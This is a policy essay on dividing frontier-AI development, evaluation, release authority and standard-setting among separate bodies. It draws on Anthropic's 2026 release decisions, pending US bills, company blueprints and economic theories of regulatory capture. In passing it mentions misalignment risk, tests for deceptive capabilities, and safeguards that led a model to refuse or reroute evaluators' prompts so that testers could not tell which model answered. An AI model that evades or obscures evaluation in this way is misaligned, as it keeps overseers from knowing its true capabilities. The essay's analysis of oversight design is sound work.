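# Should the bodies that build AI, evaluate it and authorize its deployment be separate?

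## The three jobs and the ways to divide them

Before an advanced AI model reaches the public, someone has to build it, someone has to test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and someone has to decide whether to release it. As of late 2026, the company that built the model usually does all three jobs. Several rival proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give some of this work to other bodies, so that a company with money at stake is not the only judge of its own product. Governments have divided their own work in similar ways since the 1980s, with mixed results, and their experience is the largest body of evidence on what happens when connected public tasks go to separate organizations.

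### A release decision inside one company

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organizations. Outsiders can follow the decision in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document it publishes with each release.

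Anthropic trained the model, and its own staff ran most of the evaluations. Outside experts in biological and chemical defence worked through weapons scenarios with the model, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic says its outside testers' findings informed its risk determinations and its launch decision.

Anthropic drew the conclusions itself, and they took some judgement. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it asks whether a model could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Expert reviewers scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight that few specialists in the world could offer. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, with some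 uncertainty, that the model fell short of the threshold. In the same document, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had left it less certain, and it then released the model.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. Afterward, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the company relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers'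 systems already pose.

This arrangement can also lead a developer to withhold a model from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its capabilities had grown so much. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

### Why setting the standard is a fourth job

The *developer* is the company that trains a model and usually also sells access to it. An *evaluator* tests the model, or checks the developer's safety practices, and reports the findings. The *deployment authority* has the power to allow, delay, set conditions on or stop the model's use. Anthropic filled all three roles in September, with some help on the evaluation.

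But a score of 2 out of 4 is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a threshold. The *standard-setter* decides what counts as safe enough and what evaluators have to test.

A dispute in November 2026 concerned whether an Anthropic model had crossed the company's threshold for the automation of AI research. One way a model can cross it is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as progress at twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without significant AI help, where automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Shortly before Anthropic released the model, Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with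 the company's decision on biological weapons but rejected this one, and complained more generally that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition.

More measurement would probably not have ended that argument. Anthropic's policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity, so someone has to decide which of the two an estimate like METR's bears on, and what follows when the best guess is just under the threshold but the upper end of the range is well above it. An evaluator can supply the estimate, but both of these are questions about the standard.

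A developer can also change the standards without changing who builds, evaluates or authorizes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. The new policy still promises a delay in some cases where Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and this argument deserves weight. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who apply the policy, also propose changes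 to it, subject to the board's approval, and an entirely independent evaluator would not have changed that.

Some of the rules Anthropic works under are written by others, and it keeps a separate compliance framework for Californian and European law. It also concedes in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

### Degrees of separation

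The smallest step is to give the jobs to separate teams in one company. Anthropic's policy has elements of this. Staff can report suspected breaches to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports. Colleagues can share files easily and know where to look, but they all work for the same chief executive.

An outside evaluator under contract is further removed from the developer. The arrangement is *developer-pays* if the developer both chooses and pays the evaluator. An *embedded evaluator*, who works inside the developer with access close to that of an employee, also belongs here, since the relationship still rests on an agreement between the two. Outside evaluators can disagree with the developer in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated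 research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a survey on which the company had relied, but METR had no power to stop anything. Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for one.

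A government can go further and license private evaluators, called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), to check AI systems against public standards. The state can then remove a careless evaluator by revoking its licence, but licensing doesn't settle who pays the evaluators. If developers can choose among licensed evaluators, a lenient one gains customers. Keeping evaluators independent of developers therefore also requires independent funding, such as a levy that all developers pay into a common pool.

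The last degree is a separate public body. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, tests frontier models. A public evaluator need not have a veto. A government can leave the release decision with the company, give testing and approval to one agency, or divide those jobs between two agencies.

Each of these describes a legal position, but a body can be legally separate and still depend on the developer for money, staff or information. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers cover several forms of dependence. A reviewing organization may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the review may not have family, romantic or household ties with anyone there. The reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. However, Anthropic selects the reviewers, in consultation with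 the board and with the trust's approval.

Information is harder to secure than money. Anthropic supplied non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR also acknowledges that AI companies have given it model access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But a private nonprofit has no legal power to demand any of this, and a company that dislikes the results can share less next time. A public body may have that power but still depend on the industry for staff, if few people outside it know how to test a frontier model and developers pay better.

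### New Public Management as a comparison

New Public Management (NPM) refers to a wave of public-sector reforms, from the 1980s on, that relied on separate units, targets, contracts and competition. One of its doctrines was to split policy from delivery, so that a ministry decides what a service should achieve and a separate unit runs it with more freedom over money and staff. Another was to split the purchaser from the provider, so that a health authority, for example, buys treatment from hospitals under contract instead of running them.

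These reforms typically produced agencies. Dan, in *The Effects of Agency Reform in Europe*, uses the now usual definition of an agency as a public organization that is structurally separate from the ministries and operates under more businesslike conditions than the core bureaucracy. *Agencification* is the transfer of government tasks from a ministry to such a semi-autonomous body.

The reasoning, which came largely from economics, was that managers with discretion and the right incentives would use specialist knowledge and respond to the people they served, while a large ministry would not. Reformers expected lower costs, more innovation, better quality and more choice, without a significant loss of equity or access. They also expected public accountability to improve, since a unit with one task and published results is easier to judge. Dan points out that the original model focused on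 what each unit produced and left out fragmentation, coordination and the performance of the whole system.

The same legal form could also serve opposite purposes. In Britain in the 1990s, as Dan recounts, people widely saw agencies as a way to give operational work more autonomy from ministries. In the Netherlands, some favoured agencies because ministers could supervise them more closely than the more independent bodies then in fashion. An organization chart is therefore weak evidence of how independent two bodies are of each other.

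The OECD's *Organisation of public administration* (2021) describes how many countries in the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, later brought core functions back into ministries once the drawbacks of "agency fever" became clear. Many studies examine what agencies achieved, but Dan found far more evidence on their internal processes than on results for citizens.

This record is useful for AI oversight because it concerns the same design problem. A contract, a report or a set of indicators has to connect the body that has the knowledge to the body that has the authority. Reformers tried this in many countries over decades, and there is no comparable experience with AI yet.

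The comparison is loose, however. Most NPM reforms divided public bodies that delivered routine, countable services such as lessons, licences or medical treatments. The builder of a frontier model is a private firm that owns the model, earns money from it and employs most of the people who understand it. Ministers did not create the firm and cannot merge it back into a department. The work is not routine either. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

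When a ministry set up an agency, it moved work away from a minister who already answered to parliament, so accountability could suffer. Moving the evaluation of AI out of a company might instead add public accountability where there was little. Sector regulators are a closer comparison in this respect. Many governments created them when they opened state monopolies in energy, communications or transport to competition. According to the OECD, regulators often stand at arm's length from ministries so that the public can trust their decisions to be impartial.

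### Four tests

*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A formal reporting line is not enough. In Kosovo, more than 30 agencies answer to almost nobody in practice because they report only to parliament, which the OECD found lacks the capacity to supervise them.

*Fragmentation* is the division of a connected task among bodies that fail to coordinate. Dan's review includes a 2008 study of Belgian agencies in which Spanhove and Verhoest reported a decline in policy cohesion, communication and collaboration.

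*Information loss* occurs when one body's knowledge reaches the deciding body late, distorted or not at all. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model from Anthropic, because its safeguards made it refuse some of their test prompts or pass them to a weaker model. Testers could not readily tell which model had answered. Anthropic had access to the version without those safeguards.

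*Blame shifting* occurs when one body passes blame for a failure to another because responsibility was divided. Suppose a model passes an outside test, wins approval and then causes harm. The developer says that the model passed the test, the evaluator says that its contract covered only a narrow set of risks, and the deployment authority says that it relied on what the other two told it.

A single company that does all three jobs performs better on these tests than one might expect. It does not have to coordinate with another body, its evaluators can easily get the data, and it has few others to blame. It is weakest on accountability, because the people who approve a release answer mainly to their own board, often after the decision has been made. Dividing the jobs to fix this weakness can easily worsen performance on the other three tests.

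## What the current proposals would separate

The main US proposals of 2026 would all assign some of the evaluation to someone other than the developer. They differ on who writes the standard, who pays the evaluator and whether anyone outside the company can stop a release. Developers wrote several of these proposals and would be subject to the rules they recommend.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would make CAISI permanent and let it license IVOs. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain a licensed IVO to check whether it followed its own safety framework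 and whether that framework was good enough.

If an IVO found that a breach posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who had signed up for referrals. The attorneys general could then ask a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $1 million a day. The evaluator would make the finding, an attorney general would choose whether to sue, and a judge would rule on the case.

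Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. In September LegiScan (2026), a legislative tracker, still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. One committee had also advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

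The FRONTIER Act would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, license IVOs. Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. The developer could pay this auditor as long as the fee did not depend on the result and neither had a financial interest in the other. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also retain an IVO to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models they use only internally. The IVO would report at least every six months.

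The bill would separate a model's builder from its tester but leave the tester to set much of the standard. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk that it helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Evaluators cannot apply this standard without benchmarks and thresholds. Each IVO proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence, and the Under Secretary approves them and sets minimum requirements.

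The Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to temporarily suspend or restrict a model. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

### What the developers propose

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the text with a commentary on each provision. Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to deploy the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants developers to hire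 an outside auditor every year, and wants assessors certified by CAISI to carry out periodic technical reviews.

Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would require developers above a certain size to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review of the company's conclusions. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. The government or a common industry fund could pay for the evaluations. Anthropic also thinks a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluator's job itself.

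Anthropic leaves open how much power the government should have. An agency might bar a company from further releases, or it might have to ask a court to do so. One optional safeguard against overreach would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. These violations would include a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the company's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. This option would give the evaluator a great deal of power, because the agency would have no ground for stopping a dangerous model if a qualified evaluator with proper access were too lenient.

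Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These controls would apply well before any public release, which matters if the danger comes from models a company uses internally.

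In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization that oversees US brokers, with funding from the brokerage industry and supervision from a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the AI version in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deploying a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, also modelled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

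### A government examiner

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give most of the work to the government. It published its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. According to ARI, the Trump administration was already regularly blocking releases at the time, based on unspecified criteria.

The June draft had the same IVO judge whether a developer follows its published framework (compliance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). ARI separates the two judgements. Private verifiers could eventually do much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy.

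Government examiners would conduct all the examinations at first. Once enough accredited IVOs existed in a field, such as biological weapons, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the final phase, the government would assign a second IVO to take over most of its examinations. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer. Senior officials could halt a model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

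This design separates the developer from everyone else but does little to separate the other jobs from each other. ARI would allow a single department to set the standards, examine developers against them and impose penalties. That should reduce the coordination problems and the loss of information. But a regulator that examines companies against its own standards has a reason to overlook evidence that the standards were poor. As a partial remedy, ARI proposes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, review each function before the whole scheme expires after nine years.

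### Rules already adopted

Illinois's SB 315 already requires outside audits, but the FRONTIER Act would override it. The Act's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law, along with California and New York statutes, as targets of a clause that would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

The bill could leave a gap between state and federal oversight. It sets no delay for the clause that would replace state laws, but the first compliance audits would not be due until a year after enactment. The first IVO assessments could come later still, because they are due a year after the Under Secretary licenses an IVO that can do the work. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint could also replace state laws before the federal system works.

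Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the evaluator, while the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act.

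States have also tried voluntary certification. Connecticut created a pilot this spring in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. Virginia ordered a study of the idea, and a California bill that would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits failed.

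### The designs side by side

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who evaluates | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who can stop a release | If the evaluation is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, through licensing and rules | Licensed IVO | Developer | A court, at the request of an attorney general | The release need not wait |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets a general test, the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements, IVOs propose methods | Outside auditor, plus an IVO for the largest developers | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The release need not wait |
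| Anthropic's framework | Developer writes its safety framework, agency sets standards for evaluators | Developer and an independent evaluator | Developer, with pooled funds and random assignment as options | An agency or a court, depending on the option | The agency could seek to bar further releases |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, which develops methods with industry | CAISI before release, private assessors at intervals | Government funds CAISI, developer hires its auditor | Only the developer | The developer may release without penalty |
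| Hassabis's plan | Industry-funded standards body | The same body | Industry funds the body | Taking part would become a condition of US release | The review window is up to 30 days |
| ARI's blueprint | Government | Government, later joined by IVOs | Developers pay into a public fund, and choose one IVO while the government later assigns another | Federal officials for 72 hours, then a court | No fixed window, but a dispute over a safeguard halts deployment |
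| EU Code of Practice | The Code, with risk tiers that the developer defines | Developer and external evaluators | Developer | European Commission, under the AI Act | The release can go ahead if no qualified evaluator is available |

The proposals disagree most in the last column. In OpenAI's design, a slow evaluator loses its chance to influence the release. In Anthropic's, a missing evaluation is a violation that could block the developer's next release. Both designs give someone a reason to delay. Under OpenAI's, a developer could answer CAISI's questions slowly and wait for the deadline, while under Anthropic's, an evaluator that holds up a release gains bargaining power over the company.

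### One adverse finding under two designs

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can give users help with a biological weapon beyond what they could find in public sources, and that its safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic.

CAISI is the evaluator under OpenAI's blueprint. It discovers the problem before release and recommends stronger safeguards. The developer publishes the finding along with its own objections and releases the model on schedule. Customers, journalists and Congress can see the disagreement, so the company has to explain itself, but it faces no penalty for going ahead. If the model later contributes to an attack, victims can try to hold the developer liable. If CAISI had still been testing when the deadline passed, the developer could have released the model before anyone outside the company knew of the problem.

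Khan objects that a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe, and that the rule on deadlines constrains developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also grants that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its public.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires an IVO to evaluate its model. The IVO works to its own reporting schedule, so the model may already be on sale when the IVO discovers a risk. The IVO then has to decide whether the risk is "imminent", which the bill defines only as present or impending.

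If the IVO decides that it is, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but need not agree, and has no deadline for deciding. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary again finds an imminent risk.

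If the IVO decides that the risk is serious but not imminent, the model stays on sale. The IVO has seven days to send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold it from the government. The developer then has a week to describe its response, and the IVO has another week to judge whether that response is adequate. The government receives the response and the IVO's assessment within 21 days of the developer's receipt of the report. The bill would fine a developer that skipped one of these steps. It would not itself require the developer to make the recommended correction, although later regulations could.

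Much therefore depends on one word, which a company hired by the developer is the first to apply. The Secretary can act without a referral, but would need to learn of the problem and understand it.

The bill gives the IVO some reason to be candid. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but it keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the developer failed to act. The June draft had no such exception. But both texts protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners do the same work, but thinks it would be disastrous to keep that protection once the public depends on private verifiers.

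### Private certifiers, public examiners or insurers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball supplied much of the case for IVOs. Hadfield's "regulatory markets" would make developers buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to public safety goals. Ball calls a similar scheme "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Supporters argue that companies understand frontier models better than officials do, and that fixed rules become outdated quickly. They say private verifiers work closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to improve their methods. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

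The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, backed the failed Californian bill and has spent two years developing the IVO model, so it has a clear stake in the outcome. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. Fathom also praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing verifiers refine their own methods. These positions are in some tension, because verifiers that choose the tests also help decide what counts as safe. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks on catastrophic risk.

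Khan doubts that a private market is necessary. Governments usually turn to licensed assessors when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government examiners might start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. ARI expects that the number of models and tests will eventually outgrow the government's capacity, but sees no reason to depend on IVOs before then. Staffing the government's work would be difficult, and Khan notes that faster hiring would not close the pay gap with industry. Private verifiers would need the same people, though they could probably pay them more.

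In an essay for AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI objects to developers selecting and paying their own verifiers, arguing that this gives the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Experiments can test how strongly such payments affect auditors.

The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to examine the model carefully. This argument seems most persuasive for harms near the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's range, such as an incident that causes $1 billion in damage. It is weaker for the worst cases because an insurer cannot lose more than it has, so the risk of a loss large enough to bankrupt it many times over would barely affect the price of a policy.

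### Who pays for the standard

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a stake in these proposals. OpenAI's design leaves the release decision with companies like itself, and rules that oblige competitors to match Anthropic's existing practices would burden Anthropic relatively little.

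The charge covers two worries. The first is that expensive evaluations keep new companies out. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by requiring IVOs only for companies with billions in revenue, although Khan points out that such duties can still burden companies about to reach the frontier. The second worry, about measurement, has more force. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers and use measurements they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, even if a public agency publishes the benchmark.

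Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a remedy for the second worry. They would separate three functions and fund each differently:

- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- **Infrastructure** consists of shared testing tools. AI companies would fund it through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation** would go to institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organization RAND and the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology.

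They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They note that FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts by giving public members a majority on its board, but warn that those members' own interests can shift over time. The protection from separate funding would not depend on who sat on the board. They would also tie each company's multi-year funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

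Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards institute. They and their co-author now work at think tanks, and they have a modest interest in the plan because it gives think tanks and nonprofits a central place. The plan would protect the standard from industry money better than any of the bills or blueprints in the table. But its three functions do not include the release decision, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide who acts on a bad result.

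## What theory predicts about dividing the jobs

Economists have studied divided oversight since the 1980s, mostly with factories, utilities and public agencies in mind. They have identified the conditions under which an evaluator will investigate thoroughly and report the truth, and under which someone will act on the report. Their theories do not establish whether separation is good in general.

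### When the evaluator sides with the developer

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analysed an organization with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor watches the agent, and a principal relies on the supervisor's reports. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal can see how many parts arrive but not how good they are.

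If the principal can observe every payment among the three, the problem is easy to solve. A fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the principal can cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when the engineer underreports faults and they share the money an honest report would have cost the worker. If the principal has no other sign of quality, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal gains nothing by hiring an engineer.

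In AI oversight the public is the principal, the evaluator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent. Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. An AI evaluator might hope for a renewed contract, early access to the next model or a job. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) notes that such deals rest on an informal promise, which the official can't be sure the firm will keep. A job is more visible than a bribe, and a firm can gain a great deal by rewarding a compliant regulator in public.

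Tirole also argued that long relationships make collusion easier, which might explain why organizations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. This is a reason to rotate embedded evaluators among developers, although they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. The theory makes an exception for a supervisor who can bear the whole financial risk of the outcome, because such a supervisor has nothing to gain from hiding bad news. This exception supports the case for compulsory insurance, at least for harms that an insurer could afford.

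### Splitting the evidence between evaluators

A second evaluator can help even if both can be corrupted. Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting supervision among several regulators can make regulatory capture harder.

Laffont (2000) sets out a closely related calculation in *Multiregulation and Development*. A monopoly has low costs but profits if the government thinks they are high. A regulator may find proof of the low costs, and the government has to make reporting it at least as attractive as the firm's bribe for hiding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secret is worth $100 million to the firm and that two independent tests each have a 60 percent chance of producing proof.

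A single regulator who runs both tests finds proof 84 percent of the time. To keep the regulator honest, the government must match the firm's bribe each time, which costs it $84 million on average. If a different regulator runs each test and both find proof, neither can sell its silence, because the other will report the proof anyway. A bribe can keep the proof secret only when exactly one regulator finds it. That happens 48 percent of the time, so the government's average cost falls to $48 million. The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator, though its reward for honesty might be a licence or a reputation instead of cash.

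The saving disappears if the regulators can share information before deciding whether to take a bribe. Laffont calls the assumption that they won't collude the major weakness of this line of argument. That assumption looks doubtful for frontier AI, where few people have the skills and many of them know each other. Keeping evaluators apart may also hide a danger that becomes clear only when someone combines two partial findings.

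Governments can also have different bodies monitor safety before and after an accident. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares this arrangement with a single monitor. A firm can spread its favours to a single monitor over a long relationship. If the monitors are separate, the first knows that a later investigation may expose both the firm's carelessness and the deal that hid it. One of the paper's examples is Canada's Department of Transport, which for many years set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran air traffic control and investigated accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. By the same logic, the bodies that cleared an AI model shouldn't lead the inquiry into harm it later causes. That inquiry would be a fifth job, alongside building, evaluating, authorizing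 and setting the standard.

### An advocate for each side

Even an honest evaluator may not search very hard for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that it is easier to motivate two people to search for opposite kinds of evidence than to motivate one person to search for both.

In *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker can choose one of two changes or keep the status quo. Evidence for only one change justifies making it, while evidence for both or neither justifies keeping the status quo. The decision maker can't prove in court what the investigators found or how hard they worked, so the investigators' pay can depend only on the decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence for both changes therefore earns no more than one who did nothing.

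Suppose, for example, that each search costs $1 million in effort and succeeds 30 percent of the time. A lone investigator who searches on one side produces a change 30 percent of the time, and searching on both sides raises this to only 42 percent, because the findings sometimes cancel out. To make the second search worthwhile, the decision maker has to offer about $8.3 million per change, which averages $3.5 million for $2 million of effort. Two advocates, each paid only when the decision goes their way, will do the same work for $2 million on average. If searches succeed more than half the time, no reward for change can persuade the lone investigator to do both, since the second search makes a change less likely.

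A developer already acts as an advocate for release. This theory suggests giving it an opponent whose standing depends on finding dangers, and keeping the deployment authority neutral. However, the theory assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, and a developer that controls access to its model can conceal a good deal.

The order of the searches also matters. Beniers and colleagues point out that when both advocates search at once, an early success by one discourages the other, so the decision maker has to pay more to keep both working. Taking turns avoids this. For example, a developer could present its case for safety before the evaluator attacks it. But taking turns is slower, so a fixed deadline leaves less time for searching. Under a thirty-day review like the one Hassabis proposed, the evaluator would go last and have the most to lose from any delay.

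### Requiring two approvals

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz asked in 1986 how many fallible people should have to approve a project. Suppose each reviewer passes 90 percent of safe AI models and 20 percent of unsafe ones. The table below shows the results from the formulas Laffont gives for their theory. In the row for shared errors, both reviewers rely on the same data from the developer and make the same mistakes.

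| Rule | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 81% | 4% |
| Both must approve, shared errors | 90% | 20% |
| Either approval is enough, independent errors | 99% | 36% |

A second approval helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make independent errors. If each reviewer passes 20 percent of unsafe models and their errors are independent, only 4 percent get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, the second approval changes nothing. If they share their errors in half of all cases, together they pass 85.5 percent of safe models and 12 percent of unsafe ones. A second evaluator should therefore run its own tests on the model, not just review the developer's results.

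Adding a second reviewer stops more unsafe models but also blocks more safe ones. If 950 of 1,000 models are safe, one reviewer would release 855 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, while two independent reviewers would release about 770 safe models and 2 unsafe ones. The second review therefore stops 8 unsafe models and blocks about 86 safe ones, which is worthwhile if an unsafe release does at least 11 times as much harm as a safe release does good. Catastrophic risks would easily meet that condition. Laffont also concludes that joint approval suits decisions about public health and security, where mistakes can threaten a whole society. The loss from blocking safe models may be smaller in practice, since a developer can usually fix and resubmit a blocked model.

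The last row of the table describes a licensing scheme in which a developer can take a rejected model to another evaluator. If the developer can try five licensed evaluators whose errors are independent, an unsafe model would eventually pass 67 percent of the time. Anthropic's worry about evaluator shopping therefore matters even if every evaluator is honest. A rule that one evaluator's refusal binds all the others would prevent such shopping.

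Reviewers may also become less careful when they know that someone else will check. If each lets through 45 percent of unsafe models instead of 20 percent, the two together let through about 20 percent, the same as one careful reviewer.

### Reports that grow vaguer

A developer usually knows more about its model than the people who will judge it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what an informed sender will tell a receiver who then makes a decision that affects them both. In their model, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the reports become less informative as the two parties' interests diverge.

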